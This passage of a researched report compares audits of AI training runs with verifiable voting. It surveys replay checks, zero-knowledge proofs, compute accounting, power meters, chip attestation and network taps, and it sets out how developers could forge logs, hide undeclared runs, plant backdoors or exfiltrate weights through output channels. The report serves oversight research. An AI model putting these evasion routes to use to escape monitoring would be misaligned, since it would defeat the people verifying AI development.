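| During training | Saves checkpoints and the weights behind each logged hash | The chips hash their weights at random moments |
| After training | Hands over hashes of the transcript | The auditor collects the chips' hashes and picks segments to repeat |
| During the check | Supplies the real data and checkpoints | Trusted machines repeat the segments and compare the results |

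The developer commits to the training data before anyone knows what weights the data will produce or when a chip will hash those weights. The developer therefore cannot start from a logged hash and work backwards to an innocent-looking data set. Shavit adds that auditors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a developer would not know all the tests a false transcript had to pass.

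The segments are rerun on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The auditor learns whether the segments match and whether the run followed the rules, but does not see the data or weights.

As in the Benaloh challenge in voting, the developer commits to the log before the auditor chooses what to test. The auditor can rerun a segment of training that contributed to the finished model, which is an advantage over the voter, who never tests the ballot she casts.

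Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved parts. The main one was finding a test that takes little compute to run and that a developer cannot fool, even by using more compute than the original training run.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

The idea of repeating selected segments came from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to let the owner of a stolen model show that they had trained it, and to let people who outsource training to other computers check the work. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which data went into each step, and a signature of those data. The verifier then repeats the segments in which the weights changed most. Changes in real training tend to be small, so errors in an invented record should be easiest to see where the changes are large.

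The scheme aimed to make forging a training record at least as expensive as training the model. That could deter a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but an AI developer has already paid it and might pay again to hide what it did. Researchers later showed that some records of this kind could be forged.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined proof-of-training-data as a set of tests that a developer will probably pass if it reported its data truthfully and probably fail if it did not. They describe their own tests as rules of thumb without a mathematical guarantee.

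Their first tool removes the developer's control over chance. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and both depend on a starting number called a seed. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items in the data set, and r is a random number the developer chooses so it can try several runs on the same data. If the developer later swaps a single document in the declared data, the seed changes, which changes the entire order. The saved checkpoints will no longer fit the declared order.

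The second tool relies on the fact that a model performs noticeably better, for a while, on data it has just trained on than on similar data it has never seen. The auditor can test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data declared for the segment before it. If the checkpoint shows no such advantage, the developer probably did not train on those data. With a 1% sample, these tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training, so it is practical to test every segment.

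In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the tests could distinguish honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. The tests cannot find undeclared data, because the auditor does not know what to test for. Repeating the segment's training reveals such data. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary text, the weights from the repeat clearly differed from the recorded ones.

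But someone has to choose to repeat that segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few segments. The methods also do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data do not exist when training starts and so cannot determine the seed. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning has become an important part of frontier training.

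### What a random sample can find

Suppose run 14 lasted 60 days on 10,000 chips and the auditor divides it into 1,000 equal segments. In 10 of them, the developer also used data set E. The auditor repeats *s* segments chosen at random, and for now assume that every false segment she repeats produces a mismatch. Her chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(990, s) / C(1000, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* segments out of *n*.

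| Segments repeated | Share of the run's computation | Chance of detection, 10 false segments | Chance of detection, 1 false segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | 30% |
| 950 | 95% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Repeating 100 segments takes as much computation as all 10,000 chips performed in six days. A trusted cluster with 1,000 chips would need 60 days to do this, as long as the original run took. The developer also has to store the checkpoints until the auditor has finished, and Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes.

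Sampling works much better against widespread cheating. If the developer had used data set E in 100 of the 1,000 segments, an auditor who repeated only 30 segments would have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

This also helps in large elections, but a dishonest developer may not need to cheat on a large scale. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Those data points could all fit into one segment, and an auditor who repeated 300 segments would then have a 70% chance of missing them.

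### Why a repeated segment gives different numbers

With ordinary training software, rerunning even an honestly logged segment will not give exactly the same result. Computers round the result of each calculation to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

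AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between runs and between types of chip. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first but grow as training continues.

Hashes can't absorb such differences, because the smallest change in the weights produces an unrelated hash. In Shavit's scheme, the logged hash therefore only holds the developer to the weights it saved. The auditor has to compare those weights with her own as numbers. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, she accepts a segment if

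distance between repeated and recorded weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment < ε

where ε is the tolerance. If the weights moved by about 100 units and the repetition ends 2 units away from the record, a tolerance of 5% accepts the segment and one of 1% rejects it.

A tight tolerance produces false alarms. If 1% of honest segments exceed it, an auditor who repeats 100 segments of an honest run has a 63% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Loosening the tolerance lets more false segments through. If the tolerance hides half of the false segments in the earlier example, the probability of detecting the cheating falls from 65% to about 40% when the auditor repeats 100 segments, and from 97% to about 80% when the auditor repeats 300.

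An auditor can choose a reasonable tolerance by rerunning honest segments of training several times and measuring how much the results vary. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set acceptable ranges. Other researchers object to any tolerance, because a dishonest trainer could stay within the limit each time and let small changes accumulate.

The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two levels of repeatability. Deterministic software gives the same result every time on the same machine, and many AI programs already have a mode for this. Reproducible software also gives the same result, down to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. An auditor who does not have the same chips as the developer needs reproducible software.

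Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model called OPEN-1B in this way. The model has 1.61 billion weights, and training it took 27.8 days on 48 chips. Gensyn's software performs every sum in a fixed order and computes each random number directly from the seed and a position. It also hashed the state of the training at each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and check whether the hashes match exactly.

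Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. If together they checked every step, they would catch even a single false one, which a random sample could miss. This depends on Gensyn having published all the data and code and regular checkpoints, which frontier developers treat as secret. Gensyn also wrote both the training software and the program that audits it, so if both contained the same error, the audit would reproduce it exactly and so miss it. iVote's voters had the same problem with Scytl's two programs in 2019.

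Making training reproducible also made it about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software. That slowdown would be hard to accept on a frontier run. According to the leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 500 times as many chips as the reproducible run used, for more than three times as long.

### Sealing the record before choosing what to repeat

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is the most complete recent test of auditing by repetition. It considers a client who pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the company did the work as agreed. The company commits to a record of every step, including the data used, the model's error and the size of the change in the weights, and saves regular checkpoints. At the end, it seals all the records under one fingerprint.

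The auditor chooses which steps to check only after that. For each one, she loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to the chosen step, and compares the results with the record bit by bit.

The program ranks the training steps by how unusual their reported figures look and draws most of the sample from the most unusual 15%. In a typical audit of ten steps, eight come from this group and two from the rest.

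In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three falsehoods. The auditing program drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. The recorded weight change for that step was zero, but when the program repeated the step, the change was about 0.085. Training had taken about six minutes, and the audit took nearly two and a half minutes even though it stopped at the first mismatch. The random sample did not reach the other two falsehoods, but separate targeted checks caught them.

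Concentrating on unusual steps made some kinds of cheating easier to find and others harder. On a smaller model, the researchers calculated how many steps an auditor would need to sample for a 90% chance of choosing a false one. When a cheat had quadrupled the size of the adjustments at 5 of 100 steps, the auditor needed to sample 12 steps instead of 37, which cut the audit time by 49%. With 10 such steps, the time fell by 67%. When the cheat had skipped five updates instead, none of them looked unusual, so the auditor needed 46 steps rather than 37 and the audit took 38% longer.

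A real auditor could not count on these savings, because the researchers chose the sample sizes knowing which steps were false. The audited company also supplies the figures that determine where the auditor looks, so it could report unremarkable figures for false steps, much as someone rigging an election could target voters who are unlikely to check their votes. The part of the sample drawn from all steps guards against this.

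Xia and colleagues avoided the tolerance problem by making training deterministic. They repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every repeated step matched exactly. The method required the same type of chip and the same software, and it slowed training of the 7-billion-weight models by 13% to 50%.

ReplayAudit was tested on fine-tuning runs that lasted a few hundred steps at most and changed only a small set of added weights, whereas a frontier run adjusts all of a model's weights over far more steps on a huge cluster. ReplayAudit also lets the auditor see the data and checkpoints, which a client may be entitled to but a frontier developer would resist sharing. Xia and colleagues point out that even a successful audit shows only that the repeated stretches of training match the sealed record.

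### Letting someone else write the record

An auditor would have less to repeat if the developer did not write the log. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small platform built on this principle at Ghent University. Developers submit their data, settings and starting model, and the platform trains the model. It hashes all inputs and outputs, records the software it used, and signs the result as a "bill of materials" for the model.

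The platform is like a witness who watches a voter put her ballot in the box. An auditor who trusts the platform's operator does not need to repeat the training. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and confirm that a model or data set is the one in the record.

This works only if developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because such code could falsify the record. AIBoMGen therefore accepts only a few approved kinds of job, which sort tables or images into categories or predict numbers from them. The platform also does not check whether data is harmful, so if a developer submits harmful data in a valid format, it will train on that data and record it accurately.

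Vandendriessche and colleagues tested it on a computer with one consumer graphics card. The training jobs took between 13 seconds and 4 minutes, and producing the record took about 0.4 seconds regardless of how long the job ran. They call it a proof of concept that is not ready for real use, and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version. For a frontier run, the operator would need control of a cluster with tens of thousands of chips and would have to approve the developer's training code. Signing the records takes little time, so the main obstacle is probably getting developers to hand over that much control.

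### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Ideally, an auditor could check a training log without seeing the data or trusting whoever ran the computers. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a developer show that the data and code it committed to produced the weights it committed to. This is the closest equivalent to universal verifiability in voting.

Such proofs exist for small models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* mentions one system that proves a developer trained a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, under a fairness rule, while keeping both the tree and the data secret. Proving how a large model was trained is much harder. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. In October 2026 they still considered it impractical to prove every step for a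 large language model.

Researchers have pursued the narrower goal of proving how a finished model scored on a test. The developer commits to the final weights before the auditor picks the test questions, so it cannot tune the model to them. It then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. But the proof does not show how the developer trained the model. In an election, it would correspond to a proof that officials decrypted the total correctly, without any evidence of where the encrypted votes came from.

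In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs of training look impractical because existing systems translate the whole computation into a different kind of arithmetic and try to prove all of it. In their design, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, software hashes several intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. Meanwhile, devices controlled by the auditor hash the traffic between the machines. Without these devices, every commitment would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place.

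The auditor can then challenge any step. The developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the numbers agrees with the earlier hashes and the observed traffic. For each large multiplication, the proof covers 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

0.99^4605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

This makes the check of a challenged step very reliable, but a developer that cheated in one step will still escape detection if the auditor never challenges that step.

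Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, or mid-2029. They expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years. They estimate their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run the size of the one for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024.

Nobody has built the system, so both figures depend on assumptions. Most of the overhead comes from making training deterministic, for which they use a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion weights. Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of 13% to 50% on models of about that size. The two groups used different chips and training methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but the lower range may not apply to other set-ups.

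The proposal lists thirteen open problems, of which three matter most for the timetable. The first is to make attention, a central operation in language models, deterministic with little overhead. The second is to match the traffic that the auditor's devices observe to the numbers inside the computation. The third, and riskiest, is to prove that backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, was done correctly. As of June 2026, nobody had done this in the chips' own arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failure would force them to redesign the whole protocol. The nearest result they cite is a proof of one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights. The proof took about 250 seconds and used substitute arithmetic instead of the chips' own.

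The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each piece of text. Frontier developers rely on these methods, so a working prototype would still leave out much of how they train.

Another item on the list is that chips occasionally make mistakes without warning. This affects every method that requires an exact match, because a single mistake looks the same as deliberate tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such mistakes in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If 100 fell at random across the 1,000 segments of run 14 and each changed the weights, about 10% of the segments would fail an exact comparison. An auditor who reran 100 segments would then find about ten mismatches even if the developer had been honest. Like the officials who received complaints about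 iVote in 2015, she would need to know how many mismatches are normal before she could interpret them.

### Where a faulty proof would matter

An auditor who repeats a segment of training can see the numbers being compared, and if she suspects that the comparison program is faulty, she can write another. With a zero-knowledge proof, she never sees the weights or the data, so she may have no other way to notice that the proof system is faulty. The Scytl flaws of 2019, for example, let a false proof pass the same check as a true one.

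In the June 2026 design, the auditor has to rely on the cryptography, a checking program, and eight components that describe how AI chips multiply, round and perform other operations. If one of those components accepted a wrong result, a developer could exploit the flaw in many proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues at least intend the checking program to be open to everyone, unlike iVote's code before the 2019 election.

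Repetition only partly avoids the problem, because it also depends on what the developer committed to. One of the 2019 flaws arose because a hash left out part of the statement it was supposed to cover. Xia and colleagues found the same kind of weakness when they deliberately left items out of their own records. For example, without the item that identifies the agreed settings, a company could use a different starting model undetected. An earlier version of their checking program also accepted two forged records that the current version rejects.

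Such mistakes would be particularly damaging in a training run, because a developer can't go back and commit to something it left out months earlier, though it can install a corrected checking program at any time. Outsiders would therefore need to examine the format of the commitments before training starts.

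## How could an auditor know that nothing was left out?

After iVote's 2021 outage, the New South Wales Electoral Commission could count the missing votes because it had a list of the people it had approved to use the system. An auditor of training runs has no such list. A developer can start as many runs as its chips allow, abandon some after an hour and repeat others with new settings, and no outsider knows how many there should be. If the developer leaves one run out of the log, every remaining entry can still be true and unaltered, and an auditor who repeats segments of the logged runs will find that they all match the log.

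Training runs have no electoral roll, so most proposals have the auditor account for chips instead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up very little space. They say an auditor has to establish both that the developer made no large undeclared use of its known chips and that it has no large undeclared cluster elsewhere. A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the auditor checks less well, so the auditor needs good evidence about both.

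### Matching declared work to the chips

Compute accounting starts with counting chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could begin immediately if developers let them in. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The count must also include chips the developer rents from cloud companies.

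The auditor then works out the capacity of those chips over a period. If a developer has 100,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days, the capacity is

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours

Next, she adds up what the developer says the chips did. In this invented example, run 14 is one of two declared training runs.

| Declared use | Chips and time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Run 14 | 10,000 for 60 days | 14.4 million |
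| A larger training run | 60,000 for 80 days | 115.2 million |
| Serving models to users | 25,000 for 90 days | 54.0 million |
| Repairs, failures and idle time | Various | 21.6 million |
| **Total declared** | | **205.2 million** |
| **Unexplained** | | **10.8 million (5%)** |

Finally, she examines the gap. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the unexplained time is enough for

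10.8 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is equivalent to 5,000 chips working for the whole 90 days, or three quarters of run 14. A gap of 2% would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Only the larger gap could hide a run of more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. To rule out such a run, the auditor would have to account for all but about 3% of the capacity, or all but 0.3% if there were a million chips.

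Engineers may have forgotten to log small experiments, or chips may have failed without anyone recording it, so a gap does not prove that the developer hid a run. A run could also be hidden when the gap is small, because the declared figures may be wrong. The developer in this example claims twice as much idle and repair time as the auditor has left unexplained, so the auditor needs evidence that those chips really were idle.

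She also needs to know how efficiently the busy chips worked. Chips rarely reach their theoretical peak speed, and the share they achieve is called utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1% to around 90%, and that training commonly achieves about 50%. One of their methods calculates how many chip-hours a declared workload can explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

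Suppose the developer declares 40% utilisation for the larger training run but achieved 45%. The run then took 102.4 million chip-hours instead of 115.2 million, leaving 12.8 million available for undeclared work. That is more than the whole 5% gap, and nothing in the table would look wrong.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors assume a high but achievable utilisation. This can make an honest developer look suspicious. If the auditor assumes 45% and the developer achieved 40%, the auditor will find 12.8 million chip-hours that the developer cannot explain. They propose giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed utilisation. The auditor also has to check that the declared operations were necessary, because a developer could hide other work by overstating how much computation a declared run used.

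### What a power meter can add

A power meter on the cable into a building gives the auditor evidence that does not pass through the developer's chips or software. An idle chip uses much less power than a busy one, so a meter can help test a claim that thousands of chips were idle. It is much less useful for measuring how much work the busy chips did. The energy each operation takes depends on things the developer controls, such as the format in which the chip stores numbers, so the same meter reading can fit very different amounts of computation.

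Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss. They define

β = largest hidden computation the power record cannot rule out ÷ the machine's capacity over the same period

Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, they found that β could be as high as 1.16. It can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. They got 1.16 by assuming that every unknown favours the cheater at once, which may not be possible in practice. But a workload they built to test this could still hide at least 0.41. The bound fell to 0.059 only under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the auditor rerun the declared work under observed conditions.

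For the 100,000 chips in the example, even 0.059 amounts to about 12.7 million chip-hours. A power meter therefore could not confirm that a 5% gap was empty, let alone a 2% one. The measurements come from individual chips, not a whole data centre, so figures for a real site could differ. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which the auditor would have to establish separately.

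Meters may be better at showing whether a site is training at all. In most large training runs, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a data centre's power use and tested a program that looks for this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried worked in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the program detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

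These results are most relevant to a site whose operator says it only serves models to users. The main workload in the simulation used 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and the program had to decide whether that workload was training. An undeclared run using 5% of a site that openly trains models would be much harder to detect, because the declared runs produce the same kind of rhythm.

### Receipts and attestation from the hardware

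The chips could provide a record of what they ran. In a process called attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about what software it is running, and an auditor can check the signature. Baker and colleagues describe extending this to a signed certificate for each workload, which would show that particular code and data had produced a particular model.

Such receipts would help with completeness only if the developer could not avoid creating them. Baker and colleagues suggest using secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could issue a receipt for every workload and prevent the developer from deleting any. The auditor would then not have to rely on the developer for a list of runs.

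Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with some of the necessary features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But nobody has built a system of comprehensive receipts that could withstand a determined developer. Similar features also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security component in 2020 despite its high certification. They also report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind in 2024. In 2025, researchers in several studies broke hardware attestation using physical access to the machines.

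Physical access matters because a developer normally keeps its chips for years in its own buildings or a business partner's. A valid signature shows that somebody used the chip's key, so a developer that can extract the key can sign false statements about what the chip ran. The auditor therefore has to trust whoever guards the site to prevent tampering.

The auditor also has to trust the chip maker, which designs the chip, normally approves the system software, and vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip. If the maker helped the developer, or a government forced it to, a false receipt could carry a valid signature. Attestation can therefore replace trust in the developer's word with trust in the maker and the guards.

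A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put these functions in a separate secure processor beside each AI chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared workload, and control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure around both could destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering.

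Separating the two processors would let engineers design the FlexHEG processor mainly for security, whereas chip makers compete on speed and often sacrifice security for it. Engineers could also fit some versions to existing chips, but the versions that read all communication between chips would require changes to hardware that manufacturers keep secret or package with the chips.

FlexHEG devices could also block workloads that lack approval, so whoever issued the approvals could stop a company or country from using its own chips. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to agree before anyone can do this. The devices also report only on chips that have them, so the auditor still needs a reliable count of the others.

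### Recording everything that enters and leaves

An auditor could instead monitor the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all of this data. The auditor receives only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. The auditor can later pick any hash and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, where software checks it against the declared workloads.

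This would give the auditor something much closer to an electoral roll. She already holds the hashes, so the developer cannot remove any of them and must be able to explain each one. An unlogged run that sent its results out of the cluster would create traffic that no declared workload accounted for.

The developer also needs protection, because the auditor's device handles the developer's secrets. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends out, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sent nothing else. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

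The device sits at the edge of the cluster and does not observe what the chips do. It is meant to make it very hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the cluster. The biggest remaining channel is the text that models produce for users. If the auditor accepts small differences when she repeats a model's work, they could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, this channel could carry a large model out in under three days. Their main remedy is to make the model's outputs exactly repeatable.

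The design also assumes that guards and sensors have closed every other way out of the building. Nobody has built the device, although the researchers think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in a few months. They concentrated on clusters that serve models to customers, and they describe undeclared computing resources as "fully outside of the scope". A developer could therefore pass every check at one cluster while running an undeclared one elsewhere.

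### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has published a plan for a larger system built around such devices. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya designed it for rival states such as the United States and China, which he argues are unlikely to agree on a chip that both can trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

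In this plan, the network devices record all the traffic and the auditor chooses random samples afterwards. The developer sends the data for each sample to a sealed area inside its data centre. There, three sets of computers repeat the work separately, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. A result leaves the area only if all three agree. Cankaya wants the sets to have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that they are unlikely to share a fault. This separation is stricter than the one between iVote's voting and verification servers in 2015.

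If 0.1% of the recorded workloads are false and the auditor checks 3,000 at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But she can sample only workloads that left a record, so no number of checks would find a hidden run that sent nothing out of the cluster.

Cankaya suggests checking the machines' memory as a further safeguard. The auditor could fill all of a machine's known memory with random data, which would erase whatever was there before, and then ask for randomly chosen pieces. A machine that still held an undeclared model would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere should take measurably longer. Engineers have begun experimenting with such wiping, but to Cankaya's knowledge nobody has shown that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

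The plan is further from working for training than for serving users. When a model serves users, a few hundred chips can form a self-contained group, and the auditor only needs to watch the modest traffic in and out. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. The auditor would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group or use devices that can sample these much faster connections. Engineers are still studying whether such devices are practical.

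Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for a design that nobody has yet assembled. He presents the paper as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. The part on resource accounting, which would compare recorded work with the machines' capacity, is only a sketch, pending other researchers' unpublished results. Without that part, an auditor would have no good way to find a run that stayed inside the cluster.

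### Combining several kinds of evidence

Each of these methods has gaps, so Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They describe six layers, each of which could eventually check compliance from start to finish.

| Layer | What might reveal an undeclared run | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A workload receipt that matches no log entry | Some features exist, but they are probably not secure enough |
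| Network taps | Traffic that no declared workload explains | Needs new analysis methods and, for full coverage, redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with repeated segments | More activity than the declared work requires | Needs better methods and secure sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | A report from someone who knew about the run | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Answers that conflict with the log | Could start soon |
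| National intelligence | Human sources or intercepted communications | Already exists |

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly says that the vast majority of the approaches it considers need years of development, although it estimated less than two years for one version of FlexHEG. It adds that greater physical access, such as inspections, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

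The three layers that depend on people are ready sooner because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. But a developer could restrict knowledge of a secret run to a few loyal employees, and may need even fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how reliable these layers are. To protect whistleblowers, they suggest that auditors regularly meet many employees in private, so that meeting an auditor would not identify anyone as a source.

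Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three technical layers each had a 30% chance of missing a hidden run, and their failures were independent, the chance that all three missed it would be

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But chip security, network taps and power meters all depend on the people who guard the site. If there were a 10% chance that the developer could get past the guards and defeat all three at once, the overall chance of missing the run would rise to about 12%. Wilkins's assessment of iVote's security had a similar weakness. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are valuable partly because they do not depend on the equipment at the site.

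### Chips that nobody declared

All the accounting so far starts from a list of known chips. In the earlier example, a developer with another 10,000 chips at an undeclared site could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is twice the unexplained 5%, and none of it would appear as a gap in the accounting.

Researchers can find many large data centres from public information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says it finds them through news reports and satellite images, then studies them using building permits and company disclosures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies cooling equipment as the main visible feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. It concludes that sites with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, but that detection becomes intractable as sites get smaller.

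Public knowledge of where the chips are is still limited. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it had identified housed only 15% of the total. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI has not catalogued, because it focuses on large, visible ones. Even so, 4.5 million chips have no known owner, and a secret cluster of 10,000 would need only about 0.2% of them.

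A developer could also spread its chips across several smaller sites and connect them. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that some data centres are too obscure for it to find, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start at the factories and follow the chips from there.

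*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes combining sales records with satellite images and electricity data. It argues that even secret government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence, so countries could share them more easily. Chips already sold are harder to trace than new ones. If inspectors could follow every new chip, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

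An auditor of a single company has a more limited task, but finding data centres isn't enough to complete it. Epoch AI points out that a perfect description of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because AI developers often rent capacity from cloud companies. The auditor therefore needs records from the cloud companies as well as from the developer.

The auditor could also check the developer's financial records. Baker and colleagues list financial audits among the weaker checks that can support the main layers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $43 million, which should leave invoices and bank payments that an accountant can compare with the training log. If the developer forged its invoices, it would also need the cloud company's records to match. This check would miss chips that a partner or a government let the developer use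 for free.

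## How do an auditor's knowledge and interests differ from a voter's?

Voters and election authorities can have opposed interests, and researchers designed end-to-end verifiable voting for that case. The opposed interests of a developer and its auditor therefore don't make elections a poor model for training audits.

In a training audit, the auditor's interests may instead be too close to the developer's. If Maria's laptop changes her vote from A to B, she has every reason to say so. An auditor who finds a false entry in a training log may have reasons to keep quiet, because the developer usually chooses her, pays her and decides what she can see.

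### What the voter knows

The deeper difference is that a voter knows what the record should contain and an auditor doesn't. In his 2018 review of iVote, Wilkins wrote that because votes are secret, "only the voter is in a position to verify" that a vote reflects her intention. When Maria checks her vote, she compares the name on her phone with a choice she remembers making, and a dishonest computer can't change her memory. The auditor did not see the training, so she has nothing similar to compare the log with. If the log lists D as the only data set used in run 14, she reads the same entry whether or not the developer also used data set E.

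This makes a large difference to detection. In the earlier voting example, a 2% chance of exposing each of 100 altered votes gave an 87% chance of detecting the fraud. But if an auditor only compares a log's entries with one another, and the developer has made the false entries consistent with the rest, she has no chance of detecting the fraud, however many entries are false. A second auditor who reads the same log will not help. The auditors need evidence from outside the log, such as the results of rerunning segments of the training.

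Voters also lack some of the knowledge they need. Maria relies on published lists and proofs, much as an auditor would, to find out whether officials counted everyone else's votes correctly. A voter's knowledge differs most from an auditor's in the cast-as-intended check.

An auditor can show others that a record is false more easily than a voter can, because other people can repeat a training step but cannot confirm how Maria meant to vote. If the log is false, the auditor can show the mismatch to people who, like the auditor, were not present during training. The developer can prevent this by withholding or destroying the material needed to repeat the step, but the auditor can then at least report that it did so.

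| | A voter checking her vote | An auditor checking a training log |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entry | The voter's device and the election authority | The developer |
| Who knows the truth | The voter | The developer and some of its staff |
| Who supplies the checking tool | Ideally someone independent, but in iVote's 2019 app, the supplier of the voting software | The developer, unless the auditor can bring her own |
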